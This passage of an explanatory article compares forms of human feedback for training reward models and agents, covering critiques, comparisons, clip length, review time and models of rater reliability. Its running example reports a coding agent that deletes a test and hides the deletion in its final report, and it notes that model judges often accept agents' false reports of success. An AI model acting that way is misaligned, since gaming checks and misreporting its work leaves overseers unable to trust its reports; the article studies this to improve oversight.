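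Requiring agreement removes one person's odd opinions, but it also removes faults that only one person noticed. If three developers reviewed the eight-step run and only one saw that a test was missing, the filter would delete the most valuable observation. Even so, reward models trained on the remaining statements did better than a Bradley-Terry model trained on comparisons of the same answers. In a small check, a majority of the three reviewers agreed with 88.9% of the extracted statements, though they agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.45).

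Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Training usually rewards the right choice, but a guess is right half the time, so it often rewards a bad critique too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, tried to prevent this with 12,000 human critiques and 48,000 comparisons that had none. A helper model learned from the human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover, and to label each point as matched, missing or incorrect. The score for a critique is:

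2 × matched / (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

Suppose the list for the coding run has three points: the fix is right, the agent deleted a test, and the final report hides the deletion. A critique that mentions only the fix scores 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. One that mentions only the deletion also scores 0.5, so the score doesn't show which critique found the problem.

Li and colleagues therefore also use the labels as text. If all of the reward model's attempts at a comparison choose the wrong answer, they show it which points one of its critiques missed or got wrong and have it try again, without telling it which answer is right. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for two reward models.

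| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Agreement with human critiques as one number | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| The same, extended to comparisons without critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Point-by-point labels, as a number and as text | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Reducing human critiques to one number gained almost nothing over rewarding right choices, while keeping the points in each critique separate gained about three percentage points. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the method in the second row could use only the 12,000 examples with critiques, and a much stronger language model helped prepare the lists for the last row. When the researchers trained the larger model without the point-by-point reward, the share of its right choices that came with an unreliable critique rose from 17% to 26%.

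The lists ultimately come from what human reviewers wrote. If reviewers rarely notice deleted tests, the helper model will have few examples from which to learn to list them.

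## Which form of feedback teaches most for the same human effort?

A written critique carries more information than a score but takes longer to give. A developer might spend the same hour commenting on three runs or scoring thirty, and a count of labels would not show that the two took equal time. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues argue in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* that comparing methods by the number of labels is unfair, because some questions are harder for people than others. Experiments with real people can also measure labelling time, whereas a simulated rater answers instantly, never tires and never misunderstands the task.

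Asking people a harder question is sometimes worth the extra effort. In one study that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, people found it slightly harder to show the strength of a preference on a slider than to pick an option, but the learner improved significantly with the slider. In another, people who advised an agent on what to do gave more and better feedback per episode than people who only judged it, and they continued giving feedback for longer.

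### How long should a clip be?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had to decide how much behaviour to show in each comparison. Longer clips taught the reward model significantly more per clip but significantly less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a very short clip, but for longer clips their time grew roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that proportional range, and settled on one to two seconds. Raters took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average question.

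The invented figures below show how a medium-length clip can be best. In this example, a rater needs 3 seconds to understand the situation, plus 1 second for each second of clip. Information, in arbitrary units, is assumed to grow with the square root of the clip's length, because neighbouring frames are similar.

| Clip length | Rater's time | Information per comparison | Information per second of clip | Information per minute of rater's time |
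|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 3.25 seconds | 0.5 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 1 second | 4 seconds | 1.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 seconds | 6 seconds | 1.7 | 0.6 | 17.3 |
| 9 seconds | 12 seconds | 3.0 | 0.3 | 15.0 |

Under these assumptions, the best clip takes as long to watch as the situation takes to understand. A reviewer who needs five minutes to understand a software project should spend about five minutes watching the agent's work, rather than look at a single command.

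The published 2017 test of single frames against clips used answers from a program, so it shows only how much an ideal rater could convey. Short clips can confuse people, and Christiano and colleagues suspect this is why the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of the game Q*bert.

### What a long run costs to review

Five thousand comparisons took about five hours of human work in 2017. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, June 2026) reported that reviewing one run by a customer-service agent took about 20 minutes, and reviewing one by a data-science coding agent took about 30. At that pace, five hours would cover 10 to 15 runs.

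Language models also helped those reviewers, three professionals with over ten years' experience in data science, by flagging steps that looked wrong and explaining why. The reviewers checked whether each flag was in the right place and its explanation was sound. They skipped runs without flags and did not look for errors the models had missed, so labelling every step from scratch would take longer. Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours per run for SWE-bench, a set of real software problems that an experienced engineer would need about an hour to solve.

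Pass-or-fail verdicts can also take a lot of human time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected verdicts on 1,019 runs by agents that operate computers and phones, some of them 100 steps long. Three people independently read every screenshot, thought and action in a run before judging it. They also scored successful runs for efficiency and for how well the actions matched the task, and marked the types of error in failed ones. Two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Including extra checks on the hardest runs, the work took roughly 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run in the final set. Since three people read each run, a single reading averaged at most about 16 minutes.

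Once someone has read a run, answering a more detailed question adds little time. The next table uses the earlier example of a 20-step run in which each step has a 5% chance of being wrong. The times are invented, and the example assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes.

| What the reviewer does | Time | Information | Information per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the result, then passes or fails it | 2 minutes | 0.94 bits | 28 bits |
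| Reads the run, then passes or fails it | 20 minutes | 0.94 bits | 2.8 bits |
| Reads the run and names the first error | 22 minutes | 3.7 bits | 10 bits |
| Reads the run and labels every step | 25 minutes | 5.7 bits | 14 bits |

Reading the whole run and recording only a verdict is the worst use of the reviewer's time. Checking the result is the best use, but only if every wrong step spoils the result. In the coding run, a quick check of the result would miss the deleted test. Real reviewers' answers about single steps would be less informative than the table suggests, because reviewers often disagree about which step caused a failure.

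Language models could choose which runs people read, which would save time but risk missing the worst cases. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges, and even the best was right on fewer than 70% of the hardest runs. The models' typical mistake was to accept an agent's false report of success. If people read only the runs that a model rejects, they will miss the false reports it accepted. Newer models may make this mistake less often.

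### Experiments with several forms

In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) taught a robot arm with corrections, rankings of several runs, and demonstrations, in which a person guides the arm through the whole task.

Mehta and Losey first tested their method with 15 simulated people on two tasks in which the robot carried a cup of coffee. Each version of the method received six pieces of feedback. Two pieces of each of the three forms led to lower regret than six of one form or three each of any two. Among the other versions, corrections alone and corrections with demonstrations did best. But the robot updated as each correction arrived, while it received all of its demonstrations at once. Mehta and Losey think this explains the advantage of corrections, so the result doesn't show that one correction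 contains more information than one demonstration.

Fifteen real people then compared four learning methods, rather than the forms of feedback themselves. The method that combined all three forms had significantly lower regret than all three other methods on one task, and than two of them on the other two tasks, but participants didn't find it significantly easier to teach. Two of the other methods also let people correct part of a movement. A correction saves effort only when the robot is already close to doing the right thing, though, and after two demonstrations it was still so far off that participants kept demonstrating the whole task.

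Every method again received six pieces of feedback, but the effort was not equal, because guiding an arm through a whole task takes longer than pushing it once.

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) built a labelling system for five forms of feedback: overall comparisons, comparisons on particular qualities such as speed, ratings, outlines around important objects, and marks at key moments. About 100 crowd workers gave feedback. The large experiments used only overall comparisons, so they can't rank the five forms, but they show how human answers differ from simulated ones.

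In five Atari games, with 2,000 comparisons for each, agents trained on the workers' choices scored higher on average than agents trained on a program's choices. The gap was large in Breakout (33.5 against 3.0) and negligible in Pong (18.6 against 18.5). On three simulated driving tasks, the average success rate was 71% with human choices, 63% with the program's choices and 70% with a carefully written reward function. Results for simulated walking robots were more mixed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people consider the situation as a whole while the program's choices are short-sighted, which fits the delivery game's finding that people look beyond the rewards in a clip.

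Good instructions also take human effort, which a count of labels leaves out. For one driving task, Yuan and colleagues gave workers five examples with detailed explanations and discarded labels from workers who did badly on test questions. Agreement with experts rose to 98%.

Ratings have been tested less with real people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated runs, and policies trained on their ratings did slightly worse than policies trained on simulated ratings. The simulated rater gave similar ratings to runs with similar returns, but people often didn't.

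*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) used only simulated scores. An agent on an eight-by-eight grid had to collect three coins, reach a goal and avoid a dangerous square. It received one score at the end of each episode, on a scale with four or six levels. Each experiment ran for 6,000 episodes and was repeated 20 times. The agent learned to do the task, but more slowly when some scores were random. A scale with more levels can carry more information, but simulated scores can't show whether people would use the extra levels consistently. At 10 seconds per score, a person would need nearly 17 hours to score 6,000 episodes.

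How a robot asks for feedback may matter as much as the form of feedback. In a study described in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people gave a real robot arm three demonstrations per task. The robot asked for them with no context, after showing what it had learned so far, or with an explanation meant to help people give more informative demonstrations. The number of demonstrations was the same in all three cases, but watching a run or reading an explanation also takes time.

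None of these experiments compared forms of feedback at equal human time, so they can't settle which one teaches most per minute.

### Every response as a choice

A learner can also combine several forms of feedback. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat each response as a choice from a set of options, even if nobody showed the person a list. Each option stands for some behaviour by the agent.

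| Response | Options the person had | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two runs | The runs themselves |
| Demonstration | Every run they could have performed | The runs themselves |
| Correction | Every change they could have made at that point | The original run with that change |
| Stop | Stopping the agent or letting it continue | The run so far followed by inaction, or the full run |
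| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval | The agent's run, or the run the person expected |
| Instruction in words | Everything they could have asked for | Any run that fits the words |

People are more likely to choose an option if its behaviour has a higher return:

P(person chooses an option) = exp(β × its return) / sum of exp(β × return) over all options

The number β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best option. With two runs and β = 1, the choice model is the Bradley-Terry formula.

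The learner combines responses by multiplying their probabilities. In the earlier example, a developer chooses between a run with the fix alone and one that also deletes the test. The probability of choosing the fix alone is 98% if deletion is harmful and 27% if both steps deserve equal credit. After seeing that choice, a learner that started undecided would be 79% sure that deletion is harmful. If the developer also corrects an agent by telling it to keep the test, and the learner treats this as a choice between the same two runs, its confidence rises to 93%.

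The multiplication assumes that the developer's mistakes are independent. A developer who misunderstood what the test was for may make the same mistake in both responses, and the learner will count it twice.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Suppose the developer stops the agent just before it deletes the test, intending to redirect it. A learner that uses the table will compare the planned run with stopping there. It will conclude that the developer would rather leave the bug unfixed than lose the test, when the developer wanted to keep the test and fix the bug. The form of feedback a person chooses can also be informative, since someone who stops an agent could have corrected it instead.

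### When the learner trusts people too much

The learner also needs a value for β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. Suppose deletion is harmful, but a tired developer picks the run with the deletion by mistake. An undecided learner that assumes β = 1 then assigns 98% probability to equal credit, the wrong explanation. If it assumes β = 0.1, it assigns only 57%. With the lower β, the learner also gains less from each correct answer, so it needs more of them.

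Different forms of feedback need different values of β, because a person may compare two robot movements easily but struggle to steer the robot. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* generally assumes that demonstrations are the best possible behaviour by the person's own standards, which would be risky if the controls were clumsy.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated β by telling people which rewards to pursue and measuring how well their feedback matched those rewards. On a simple grid, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made no real difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the learner could choose which form of feedback to ask for.

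In simulations, estimating β, a single number for reliability, also partly compensated for raters who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moment, but not for raters who were too optimistic.

The most informative form depended on β too. Even with the same β for both, demonstrations taught more than comparisons when people were reliable, but less when they were not. A careless demonstrator can choose any of a huge number of runs, many of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison, the learner can choose two runs whose difference matters. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were best at the start and comparisons were best later, but Ghosal and colleagues show that this order isn't always right.

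A learner could account for human time by dividing the expected information from each question by the minutes needed to answer it. If a demonstration provides 3 bits in ten minutes and a comparison provides 0.5 bits in one minute, the comparison is the better choice. Jeon and colleagues say answering time would be easy to add to their formula. Ghosal and colleagues left time and mental effort for later work.

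### Choosing a form for the task

Given the human effort described above, quick verdicts are the better choice for long agent runs when the result exposes every serious error. When the result can hide serious errors, a reviewer who has already spent 20 minutes reading should also name the worst step and explain the problem. The table compares the main options.

| Form | What it reveals about single actions | Main distortion | Human cost | Tasks it suits |
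|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory score, or pass or fail | Nothing directly, though many varied runs can reveal patterns | Luck and a good ending can hide bad decisions | Low if the result is easy to check, otherwise a full reading | Problems with checkable answers |
| Trajectory comparison | The combined effect of all the differences between two runs | One striking difference can outweigh the rest | Two readings | Short answers and open-ended writing |
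| Segment comparison | Which few steps deserve credit | The choice depends on what the rater expects to happen next | A few seconds for a short clip | Games and robot movement |
| Step labels | Whether each step looked right | Reviewers disagree about causes and miss delayed harm | A full reading, plus time for each step | Proofs and tasks with clear subgoals |
| Correction | A better action at one point | The suggestion may be only good enough | Someone has to know what to do instead | Agents that are already nearly right |
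| Intervention | Roughly when something went wrong | People react late, and silence may mean that nobody was watching | Constant attention | Dangerous actions that a person can see coming |
| Free-text critique | Which step was wrong, why, and how to fix it | The writer leaves out whatever they missed or thought minor | A full reading, plus time to write | Open-ended work where the reasons matter |
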